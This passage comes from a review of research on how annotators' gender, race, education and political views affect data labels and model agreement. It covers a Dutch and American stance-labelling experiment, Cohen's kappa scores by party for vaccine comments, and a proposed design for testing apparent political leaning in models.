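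The annotators' backgrounds made little difference to how often the models agreed with them. The estimated probability that a model would agree with one group over another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no preference. The preferences also changed between tasks. For example, the models tended to agree more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but less in one of the toxicity tasks.

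The study is reassuring about annotators' gender, race and education, but it has no data on their political views. Models could still agree more with left-wing or right-wing annotators, especially about political texts.

### Whether annotators' political views matter

van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, tested the influence of political views in experiments with 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read short statements on four issues and chose whether the party was in favour, against or took no stance. They could also answer "don't know".

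The researchers randomly varied whether the statement named the party or called it "X", and whether it was explicit or vague. In the American version, the explicit statement about immigration was that it should be made more difficult, and the vague one was that many immigrants are crossing the border.

Nearly all participants identified the position in the explicit statements. Overall, the distance between a participant's ideology and the party's had practically no effect on whether the participant answered correctly.

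Most participants also saw a position in the vague statements, usually a negative one. Ideological distance had some influence, but not a consistent one. Under a strict definition that counted only "no stance" as correct, Dutch participants far from the party were about 10 points more likely to be correct than those close to it. Under a looser definition that allowed reasonable inferences, American participants far from the party were about five points less likely to be correct.

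Vague statements lowered the share of strictly correct answers by 45 points when participants saw the party's name, but by only 30 points when they didn't. Hiding the name did not reduce the influence of the participants' own ideology. According to the article's abstract, an annotator's ideology can interfere with judgments of political stances, but these results support that conclusion only weakly.

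The task may also understate the influence of political views. Participants had to work out what a party wanted, which requires less personal judgment than deciding whether a post is hateful.

Other studies did find differences. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) reports that labels differed significantly with annotators' gender and political identity, for both American images and Dutch texts. For *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and Independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccines for the comment's subject, whether the person was vaccinated and whether they regretted it. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of groups and the result of a test for differences by party affiliation.

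| Label | Democrats and Republicans | Democrats and Independents | Republicans and Independents | Significant effect of affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the comment | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Vaccinated or not | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | No |
| Regret | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.37 | No |

Affiliation had a significant effect only on the label for a comment's subject. Agreement was highest on that label and nearly identical for all three pairs. As in the invented example of one-sided errors, agreement scores alone would not have shown this systematic difference.

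In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), annotators labelled comments on LGBTQ+ news as positive or negative towards LGBTQ+ people. Republicans often labelled comments differently from Democrats and Independents, although all had the same guidelines. Models fine-tuned on each group's labels reproduced these differences. The models trained on Democratic and Independent labels performed similarly, but the one trained on Republican labels performed worse on every measure.

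Researchers could test whether an agreement gap depends on who supplied the reference labels by recruiting coders from the left and the right, having all of them label both parties' texts, and reporting the model's agreement with each group separately. If the gap between the parties changes direction with the coders' politics, it isn't evidence that the model has a political leaning unless there is a reason to prefer one group's labels.
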